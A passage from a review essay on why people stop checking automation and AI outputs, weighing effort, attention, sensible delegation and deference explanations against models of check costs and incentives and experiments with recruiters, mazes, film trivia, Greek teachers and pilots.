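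In their model, the attention a person gives to checking depends on the person, the situation and the machine. Some people are readier than others to rely on automation, a heavy workload leaves less attention for checking, and a consistently reliable machine seems to need less. The model also includes a feedback loop, in which a person who checks a good machine less usually suffers no harm, learns that checking less is safe, and so checks even less.

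This loop closely resembles the best version of the effort position, in which people stop checking because accepting the machine's output and checking it have nearly the same results. But Parasuraman and Manzey do not think people have to find checking unpleasant to stop doing it. People's attention may drift away from a quiet machine because they need it for something else.

According to their review, neither expertise nor practice removes complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. These findings are weaker evidence that people can't help it than is often assumed. There is no penalty for ignoring an instruction to be careful, so someone who was merely saving effort might ignore it too. Monitoring can also improve under some conditions. In the 1993 simulation, people monitored much better when the automation's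 reliability kept changing, although no designer would want to make a machine unreliable for that purpose.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's *Human factors and folk models* (2004) objected to using complacency as an explanation. It called complacency a "folk model", a common-sense idea that researchers had mistaken for science, and made three criticisms.

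The first criticism is that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure. If investigators blame complacency for a missed fault, and their only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the fault, they have explained nothing. The second, which follows from the first, is that no observation could show such an explanation to be false, because every missed fault confirms it. The third is that people stretch the idea to cover situations it was never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

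In reply, other researchers defended three similar concepts that the same critics had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that these concepts can be defined in measurable terms. The same defence works fairly well for complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would monitor constant automation worse than variable automation, and they could have found no difference. They measured how many failures people caught, so they did not have to guess at anyone's state of mind.

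But the critics were largely right that showing an effect is real does not explain it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* acknowledges that the empirical findings lacked strong psychological theory, and offers a computer model of how people perform under automation to help fill the gap. The objection also applies to the effort position. "The operator was lazy" is no better an explanation than "the operator was complacent" unless there is independent evidence of laziness, such as better performance when the same check takes less work.

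Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later extended their criticism to the whole field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They use "irony" as Bainbridge did, to mean a solution that makes its problem worse, and apply it to their colleagues' reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

### What the attention position predicts

Both positions predict that people will miss more errors as a tool becomes more reliable, but they differ about which errors. If people are avoiding effort, they should mostly miss errors in outputs they skipped or skimmed. If attention is the problem, they should also miss errors they looked straight at, like the operators who wrote down readings without noticing them. Researchers can test this by tracking people's eye movements, or by recording which outputs people opened and for how long.

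The attention position also predicts that catch rates will improve when the person has fewer other things to do or has just had a break, even if the tool, the stakes and the work involved in each check stay the same. The effort position can explain some of this, but only with the added assumption that checking feels harder when people are busy or tired.

The effort and attention views differ most clearly about people with every reason to check. Suppose a company pays someone generously for each error they find in an AI system's work, with no time limit. On a simple effort view, the payment should solve the problem once it outweighs the trouble of checking. On the attention view, the checker will do better than an unpaid one but will still miss a larger share of the errors when one output in a thousand is wrong than when one in ten is.

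## Third position: checking less is often the sensible choice

Defenders of sensible delegation argue that it can be reasonable to stop checking a machine, whereas the effort view and the attention view both treat this as a failure. Checking a reliable machine takes time from other work, some of which may need the attention more.

### How often an ideal operator would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this case in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so there is some best way to divide those looks. Moray called operators "complacent" only if they look at an instrument less often than this ideal, "sceptical" if they look more often than they need to, and "eutactic" if they match the ideal.

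Even an ideal operator misses faults. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and the other gauges need so much attention that the operator should check this one only every 20 seconds. An operator who does exactly that will miss half of the faults. To find out whether a real operator is complacent, an investigator would have to count how often the operator checked the gauge, because a missed fault doesn't show this. In this example, whoever designed a warning that lasts only ten seconds is to blame.

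The flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran in 1993 is open to this objection because they counted the failures people caught but did not work out how often people should have checked.

Later researchers tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to every departure from it. The model gave mixed results when applied to earlier experimental data. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than others, but they improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse as they got used to a machine that rarely failed.

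### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model shows when it makes sense to check a tool's output. Check when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

As before, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, but *c* is now the cost of a check and *d* is the share of errors that a check catches.

Suppose a check costs £5 worth of somebody's time and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs £1,000. A check is then worth making if the tool is wrong more than 1% of the time. The table shows one user at three stages.

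| Stage | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Value of a check | Expected cost if unchecked | Expected cost if checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 5% | £1,000 | £25 | £50 | £30 (£25 in errors, £5 for the check) |
| Improved tool | 0.5% | £1,000 | £2.50 | £5 | £7.50 (£2.50 in errors, £5 for the check) |
| Improved tool, bigger tasks | 0.5% | £20,000 | £50 | £100 | £55 (£50 in errors, £5 for the check) |

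At first the user is right to check everything, and even with that checking, errors cost an average of £25 per output. Once the tool has improved, the user is right to check nothing, and the average falls to £5 even though nobody is looking for errors.

Then the user starts delegating bigger tasks. The tool is as reliable as before and the user still doesn't check its work, but this habit is now a mistake that costs £45 per output. A bigger task would probably take longer to check, but even a check that cost £40 would be worth making. Sensible delegation probably often goes wrong this way, since people have good reason to give more important work to a tool that has worked well. They would have to notice that the stakes had changed and start checking again, with no recent error to prompt them.

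The threshold also depends on how many errors the checker catches. If the rare-target effect reduces the catch rate from a half to a fifth, a check on a £1,000 task is worth making only when the tool is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. So evidence that people are bad at spotting rare errors also suggests that they should sometimes stop looking for them. Anything that makes checking easier, such as an explanation that is quick to verify, lowers the threshold.

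Two people may skip the same check for different reasons. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to replace talk of complacency with a distinction between failing to perceive a risk and perceiving it but tolerating it. In the model, a person who fails to perceive the risk has underestimated *p* or *L*. A person who tolerates it may have both about right and have decided that the check isn't worth £5. Accurate information about the tool would help the first person but wouldn't change the second person's mind.

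### Losses that fall on other people

The model gives the right answer for a user who bears the whole loss. If the user bears only a tenth of it, a £1,000 error costs them £100, and the error rate at which checking is worthwhile for them rises from 1% to 10%. When the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves £25 on average, but the user gets only £2.50 of that and the check costs them £5. It is therefore sensible for the user to skip the check, even though this costs other people £22.50 on average.

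*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict in more detail. A worker decides whether to do a task or give it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, and so has less reason to look for one. The employer cares more than the worker does about whether the task succeeds, and less about the worker's effort. In one example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

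For a given amount of checking, each extra bit of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. The worker therefore does best to delegate either everything or nothing, and a slight improvement in the AI can make them switch from one to the other. Huang and colleagues conclude that failures of accountability may appear suddenly. They also find that AI makes good checkers more valuable to their employers but can make bad checkers less valuable, because bad checkers rationally delegate too much. Real workers have habits and colleagues, so they may not switch as sharply. But the model shows that checking can fall too far even when nobody is lazy, distracted or mistaken about the AI.

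One remedy is to make users pay for more of the harm. A user who was liable for the whole £1,000 would check any tool that was wrong more than 1% of the time, but not one that was wrong 0.5% of the time. They shouldn't check the second tool, because the check would cost more than it saved. De Chiara, Manna and Singh reach a compatible conclusion from a theoretical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They find that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops.

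*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) studies how to share liability between a user and a manufacturer when the manufacturer decides how many situations the AI can handle without human help. Extending that range leaves the user with less to do, and perhaps less reason to stay attentive.

### What a clean record proves

The model also assumes that the user knows how often the tool is wrong. Most users have to infer this from experience, and a run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A statistical rule of thumb is that someone who checks *n* outputs and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This is because a tool with error rate *p* gets *n* outputs in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n* and lower when *p* is higher.

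Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time, which is twice the threshold for a £1,000 task. More than a third of its users will see no errors in their first 50 outputs and may conclude that they can stop checking. To be confident that the error rate is below 1%, a user would need to see about 300 outputs without an error. For the £20,000 task, where the threshold is 0.05%, the user would need to see about 6,000.

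Those figures assume that every check is perfect. If a check catches only half of all errors, the user needs twice as many clean checks, and 12,000 checks at £5 each would cost £60,000. Unchecked outputs don't count unless their errors come to light some other way. Users therefore also learn about the tool by checking it, a benefit the simple model leaves out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mentions a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

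But the 3/*n* rule gives a cautious upper limit on the error rate, and a user who wants the lowest average loss should use a best guess instead. If the user starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, the best guess after *n* perfect checks that find no errors is 1/(*n* + 2). That is about 2% after 50 clean outputs and 1% after about 100, so such a user could reasonably stop checking much sooner than the 3/*n* rule suggests. Users may also know how the tool has performed for thousands of other people, and an organisation can reduce review in planned stages as its evidence grows. But an update to the tool or a new kind of task can make an old record irrelevant.

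People sometimes rely on far less evidence than this. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from their site once while trains were running, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. But one safe walk is consistent with almost any level of risk. No automation was involved, but a user who trusts a tool because it worked last time reasons the same way.

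Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who chooses between putting more effort into each project and completing more projects. A worker who judges the AI correctly does best to put less effort into each project as the AI improves, and total output rises. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far. Over some range, a better AI then reduces total output, because the lost effort outweighs the improvement. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits as it improves, but more slowly.

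The two mistakes are therefore not equally harmful, and it matters which is more common. Qi and Wang offer no measurements of their own, but they cite a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time when the tools had made them 19% slower. But the students in Skitka's flight simulator made the opposite mistake, underestimating their aid's reliability. They still followed its wrong advice, so an accurate opinion of a tool may not be enough to make people check it sensibly.

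### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a field experiment often cited as evidence that better AI makes people careless, begins with a model of a recruiter who sees an AI system's rating of a job candidate. The recruiter can accept the rating or investigate the candidate, which is worth the effort only when the rating leaves real doubt. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and misses some errors that they would have caught with a worse AI. In the model, the combined accuracy of recruiter and AI therefore falls at first as the AI improves, then rises again as the AI approaches perfection.

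Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer for every candidate.

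One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. These were simple prediction programs, unlike today's AI agents. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of them with the AI's help, and then assessed the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

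| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect programs had "fallen asleep at the wheel". That phrase overstates the evidence. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5, where *p* here is the probability of a gap at least this large if the programs had the same effect). The difference was clearer on the scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached the usual standard of significance (*p* ≈ 0.05).

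The difference in time was much larger, but it came from the group with the worse AI. Recruiters with the 85% program spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The 75% program seems to have made people work harder, rather than the 85% program making them slack. Despite the extra ten seconds, recruiters with the 75% program did not make many more correct decisions.

Collins (2024) makes a more damaging criticism in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters using the 85% program were right only 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, which on balance made their results worse. Even recruiters whose AI was always right rejected about 15% of its advice. By this measure, the recruiters' main failing was relying on the AI too little. Collins also points out that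 the instructions described the 85% program more favourably, so the wording may have affected behaviour as much as the accuracy did.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification, but it matters here because recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The simple rule for when to check similarly leaves out the harm that a check can do. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and a checker corrects half of its errors but also spoils 3% of its right answers. In 1,000 outputs, the checker will correct 25 errors and introduce about 28, so checking would be a mistake even if it took no time or effort.

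Poor results from people working with AI can also have causes other than over-reliance. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Ni, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned an AI assistant to customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, and the best performers' service got worse. These employees used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues think over-reliance is an unlikely explanation and that the assistant disrupted the way these employees worked.

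### Why paying for vigilance gets dearer

Even when a check is worth far more than it costs, an employer may not be able to pay people to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains the reasoning and extends it.

The employer can't see how carefully a worker checks, only whether the final output is right, so the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. A worker who accepts whatever the AI produces collects the bonus whenever the AI is right, which is nearly always. Checking increases the worker's chance of a bonus only by *p* × *d*, the chance that the AI is wrong and the worker notices. The bonus must therefore be at least *c*/(*p* × *d*) to make up for the effort of a check, which the worker values at *c*.

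If a check costs the worker £5 and catches half of all errors, the bonus per correct output has to be £200 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and £2,000 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. In the second case, checking the £20,000 task would save £45 more than it costs, but the employer would have to pay the £2,000 bonus on almost every output. The employer might sensibly give up on checking, even though both sides could in principle gain from it.

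Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. With simple bonuses, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. With more complicated ones, the minimum may grow much more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

The result depends on payments never being negative. If the employer could fine the worker £2,000 for each wrong output, a worker who checked would pay an average of only £5 per output in fines, and the employer could cover that with higher wages. But few people would take a job where one missed error could cost them £2,000. The model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of dismissal, which might keep some people checking for less pay. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, casts doubt on whether professional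 norms are enough when AI rarely fails.

According to Wharton, an employer may respond by delaying the use of better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An AI that fails in predictable places would be cheaper. Suppose a tool is wrong 0.5% of the time, and all its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of its outputs. The error rate in those outputs is 10%, so the necessary bonus falls from £2,000 to £100, and nobody has to check the rest.

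Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying workers to catch them. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays £200 for each one caught, a worker who catches half of them earns an average of £5 per output, enough to make checking worth the effort. The employer's cost per output stays the same however reliable the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like the AI's real mistakes, because workers who can tell them apart will look only for the planted ones.

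## What experiments show about the cause: effort, attention, judgement or deference

Researchers can test the effort, attention and sensible delegation positions by changing the conditions under which people check a machine and seeing how many errors they catch. The positions make these predictions:

| Change | Effort | Attention | Sensible delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check takes less work | People check more and miss fewer errors | Little change, unless the errors also become easier to see | People check more wherever a check is now worth its cost |
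| An error costs the checker more | People check more | People try harder but still miss many errors | People check more, especially where they expect errors |
| The checker has nothing else to do | Little change, because ignoring the machine is still less work | People catch many more errors, at least for a while | People check more, because their time has no better use |

The effort and sensible-delegation explanations lead to nearly the same predictions about how easier checks and more serious errors affect checking, because both assume that people weigh the time and effort a check takes against its benefit. To tell the explanations apart, researchers also need to know whether the skipped checks were worth making.

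The 1993 flight simulation is still the best evidence on how people monitor automation when they have nothing else to do, and it supports attention as the cause. More recent experiments with AI have mostly varied effort and rewards.

### Making it more work to disagree

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the figure given with each table was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves but presented them as taken from the tables by an AI. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

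People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more errors through, as the effort position predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to say the AI was wrong, whether or not it was.

The extra work came only when participants disagreed with the AI, so it was not quite the effort of checking. Some participants may have noticed an error and let it pass, and others may have checked the AI's figure and found it correct. Software that lets a user approve an action with one tap but asks for a reason for each refusal would create the same imbalance.

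Some errors probably got through because many participants did not understand the rules about which emissions to count well enough to apply them. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the counting rules, although the rules were on every screen. More effort or attention probably would not have helped these participants much.

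Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a 75p bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. This was a weak test, because someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p for checking ten tables.

In the same experiment, the AI's first three figures were all wrong for some people and all right for others, yet the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. People who delegate sensibly have good reason to check a tool more carefully after it fails three times. But the group given wrong figures may not have noticed the errors, or may already have been checking as carefully as they could.

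### Making errors easier to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much work it took to find an AI's errors. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route and could check whether it went through a wall.

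Showing the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10, which people could easily solve themselves. A line drawn through the maze helped, but a written list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In one version the line turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

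These results fit the effort explanation but don't rule out the attention one. A blue line makes an error quicker to check and also draws the eye to it. Someone who was trying hard but still missing errors would benefit from the line as much as someone who was trying to save effort.

The reward experiment is harder to reconcile with the attention position. In it, 114 people worked on large mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents, although the mazes were no easier to check. Even so, drawing the route had a larger estimated effect than raising the bonus (2.5 compared with 0.9 on the statistical models' scale, which does not translate directly into percentages).

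The participants' response to the money was also roughly sensible. They earned $4 for about 20 minutes' work, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check adds an average of 0.2 cents to the bonus when a maze is worth one cent, and ten cents when it is worth 50. They earned the smaller amount in less than a second and the larger in half a minute. Someone who dislikes effort and someone who weighs it sensibly against the reward would both have checked more for the larger bonus.

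Vasconcelos and colleagues also estimated how much people valued easier checks by having them choose between more money without the route and less money with it. Participants gave up about two cents more per maze for a drawn route than for a written one. The researchers concluded that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking. That conclusion is fair for mazes, where anyone who looks carefully enough can find the error.

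### Paying people to be right

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer any question. Some could also ask an AI model, which got almost all of the questions wrong.

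In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, charged them ten cents for each wrong one, and gave them nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Answered correctly, without AI | Answered correctly, with AI |
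|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about confidence, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Asked about confidence, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminders of the rewards, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Reminders of the rewards, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people less reliant on the AI. In the experiment with reminders, for example, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But in every experiment, people with access to the AI still did worse than people without it. The money reduced the harm from the AI's advice by about a third in the last two experiments, but by only about a tenth in the one that asked about confidence.

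Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was so unreliable. But the participants had little way of knowing that, and they could reasonably expect an AI to know about films. Several more advanced models that the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right.

When right and wrong answers carry equal stakes, it pays to answer if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who had both the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without the AI. Given that confidence, answering usually made sense, but they lost money because their confidence was too high. On the figures in the table, people with the AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about eight.

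Sensible delegation does not explain why people thought the AI knew better than they did. When no money was involved, people without the AI answered about 28% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9%. Many of those with the AI must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They may have saved effort by not trying to remember the film, or they may have remembered it and believed the AI instead. The researchers did not record whether people who rejected the advice looked up the answer elsewhere, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from checking.

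Accountability can motivate people to be accurate without a bonus. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on an automated aid and the resulting commission errors. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, that study emphasised greater vigilance as the reason. If so, people can direct some of their attention when motivated, and the effort and attention explanations overlap more than they appear to.

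### "Cognitive surrender"

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

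In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% of the puzzles where it was right and 32% of those where it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who had already thought "ten cents" and then saw the chatbot agree was not deferring to it much. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, but it probably understates the effect on those who consulted the chatbot, because participants did so on only about half of the puzzles.

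In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

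The experiment combined the rewards with the feedback, so we can't tell which one worked. The rewards gave people a reason to make an effort, but the feedback let them discover that the chatbot was often wrong, and a sensible user who learned that would check it more.

Rewards and feedback also helped without AI, raising accuracy from 42% to 64% on the one puzzle each participant did without the chatbot. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. A misleading chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary group and about 19 in the group with rewards and feedback. People thought harder in general, but the harm from bad advice did not shrink.

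The remaining experiment came closest to testing workload, by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. People under time pressure solved fewer puzzles, but they consulted the chatbot about as often as the others and followed its wrong advice at about the same rate (72% compared with 75%). If a shortage of mental capacity caused the reliance, we might expect time pressure to increase it. But a deadline differs from a second task, and it also left people less time to use the chatbot.

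### The Greek teachers

In all these experiments, accepting the AI's answer could save people work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the work the same and changed only what people believed about where the answer came from.

Researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave their own grade. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student had one right and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

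When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the average error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%.

Neither effort nor stakes can explain this difference, because reading the list took the same work in both groups and the teachers had the same amount at stake. Attention could explain it only if the AI label made teachers read less carefully. Relying on the AI would have been sensible if it might have known something the teacher did not, but the list contained almost everything there was to know. Some teachers must have given the AI's harsh grade more weight simply because it came from an AI.

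However, the teachers did not defer to the AI in general. When the grade was too lenient, they ended up 1.93 points from the fair grade with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise, but when the researchers compared harsh and lenient grades directly, the label mattered significantly more for harsh ones.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent, and they attribute most of the effect to its perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The teachers do seem to have deferred to the AI, but the reason is still unclear.

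The effect of the AI label was also fairly small. The original grade was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still left almost half of that error in place. The AI label added another tenth. Some of the remaining error may have been honest disagreement about what a partly correct exercise deserves, but teachers seem to have been influenced mostly by the existing grade, whoever they thought had given it.

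Other findings suggest that people's opinion of AI affects how well they check it. The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51 or confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Among the people checking emissions figures, those who liked AI more missed more of its errors. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. These are correlations, and people who trust AI may differ from sceptics in other ways.

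### How much each cause explains

Motivation, which includes effort and judgement, explains a substantial part of over-reliance in these experiments. Bonuses of a few cents removed up to a third of the harm from bad advice about films, and a larger bonus reduced over-reliance in the mazes. Larger rewards might have done more, so motivation may explain more than these results show. It is unclear how much of this part comes from disliking effort and how much from judging that a check isn't worthwhile, because both lead people to check more when they are paid more.

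In the Greek experiment, the AI label accounts for about a tenth of the original error, and only when the AI was harsh. This kind of deference therefore looks like a smaller cause than motivation. But making checks easier would probably do less to remove it, since the teachers already had a list of the right answers.

These experiments could show little about the effects of attention. Most of the tasks took minutes, participants had no other task, and the AI made many mistakes. It got about one maze in five wrong, along with about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Neither the vigilance decrement nor the rare-target effect would be strong in these conditions, so the results apply more to someone using an unreliable chatbot for ten minutes than to someone supervising a reliable AI agent all day.

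An experiment that separated the causes would use a more reliable tool, wrong perhaps 2% of the time, and tell participants its error rate so that they had no reason to misjudge it. Participants would have to open each output to check it, so the researchers could see which ones they skipped. The researchers would independently vary how long an output takes to open, the penalty for missing an error, whether the participant has a second task, and whether the work is said to come from an AI or a colleague. A slow-loading output makes checking take longer without making the error harder to see, which avoids the problem with the blue line.

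Knowing which outputs participants skip would help to separate effort from judgement. Suppose a check is worth 20 cents to a participant, and opening the output takes time that they value at five cents. If they skip it, they are avoiding effort even though checking would leave them better off. They are delegating sensibly if they skip only the checks that are worth less than their time.

Errors that people missed in outputs they had opened would need a different explanation. If people missed fewer of these errors when they had no second task, the cause would be attention. If they missed fewer when they were told the work came from a colleague, the cause would be deference to AI. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 372 Danish doctors. They saw a diagnostic signal presented either as an AI's prediction or as the result of a common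 dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases.

The main obstacle is the cost of running long sessions or recruiting thousands of participants. Researchers would need one or the other because, at an error rate of 2%, a participant who went through 200 outputs would encounter only about four errors.

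## Evidence from cockpits and cars

Pilots and drivers work under conditions that those experiments lacked. They use the same machine for weeks or years, it rarely fails, and a failure they miss could kill them. If people monitor badly only when little is at stake, they should monitor well in a cockpit or a car.

### Airline pilots and the false fire warning

The usual starting point is a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Students with an automated aid often missed events that it failed to announce and followed its wrong advice, but the aid did not seem to make them slacken overall. According to Skitka, they found the tasks as difficult as students without the aid did, and reported trying as hard. But the questions about effort covered trying to track better and respond faster, not checking the aid against the gauges. Students who felt that the aid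 let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 with missed events and 0.66 with following wrong advice).

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) quotes the researchers' view that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". Other possible causes it mentions are that people slack off and feel less responsible when they share a task, and that they tend to obey authorities, which may include computers. The correlations best fit the explanation about responsibility, but the students answered the questions after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done.

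*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported a similar experiment with professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. During simulated flights, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators that would reveal a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

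These pilots thought they should not react to a fire warning at once, so they broke their own rule when they did. This weakens the defence that they delegated sensibly because a real fire is worse than losing an engine. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since they knew how to check and had good reason to. The experiment does not show whether they were saving effort, overlooked the other indicators under pressure, or saw them and believed the computer instead.

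It also had no comparison group of pilots flying without the warning system. Aviation Today describes another study that did compare groups: 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues also held some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Students in a later experiment, by contrast, made fewer errors when held accountable. Perhaps the pilots already felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more.

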